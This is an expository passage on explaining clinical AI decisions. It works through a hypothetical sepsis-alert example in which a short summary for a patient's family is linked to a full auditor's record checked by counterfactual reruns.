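Even a well-tested explanation must leave out part of the model's computation to be short enough for a patient or student to read. Rudin considers this a reason not to explain opaque models at all. Holm responds with the ideal gas law, which treats gas molecules as points that don't attract one another. Although this is never exactly true, the law explains why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. Chemists know that the law works badly at very high pressure. Similarly, a short explanation of a model can be acceptable if someone has checked where it stops working.

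According to *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil*, explaining a system's whole decision process is neither feasible nor necessary, although that detail becomes essential when someone has to find a fault in a particular part. This suggests keeping a summary for the reader, linked to a full record for the auditor.

Suppose the sepsis model uses 20 inputs and the average score on the ward is 0.20. The hospital might give the family this summary of the alert at 03:10:

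"The warning was mainly due to a high lactate level and low blood pressure. The software would not have sent it if the lactate level had been average. One blood test was missing, but no likely result would have stopped the warning. The record number is 88213."

Each sentence links to an entry in the auditor's record.

| Sentence | Entry in the auditor's record |
|---|---|
| Mainly lactate and blood pressure | Scores compared with the ward average: lactate +0.30, blood pressure +0.12, age +0.05, lung disease −0.05, the other 16 inputs +0.09 in total |
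| The same | Rerun with average values for everything except lactate and blood pressure: 0.63, still above the threshold of 0.60 |
| No warning with average lactate | Rerun with average lactate: 0.45 |
| The missing test made no difference | Reruns with low to high white cell counts: 0.66 to 0.78 |
| Record 88213 | Model version 4.2, all inputs, and the staff's actions |

The summary leaves out 18 of the 20 inputs, but the reruns show that this doesn't mislead the family about why the warning went out. This suggests that a summary may omit a factor only if the result would have been the same without it. The hospital should check the omitted factors together as well as separately, because small effects add up.

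The same factor may matter for one patient and not for another. A man on the ward who also has lung disease might score 0.57, too low to trigger an alert. If the model hadn't lowered his score for lung disease, it would have been 0.62 and a nurse would have come. His summary must therefore mention lung disease, even though several other factors affected his score more.

An auditor who reads thousands of full records would see that the model consistently lowers the score for lung disease, a pattern neither family could discover from a summary. The model may have repeated the mistake of the pneumonia models by learning that these patients do well without accounting for how closely doctors watch them.

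An independent expert could use the record number to rerun version 4.2 and check each sentence the family received. If the auditor later finds an error in the record, the hospital can use the same number to find and correct the letter.
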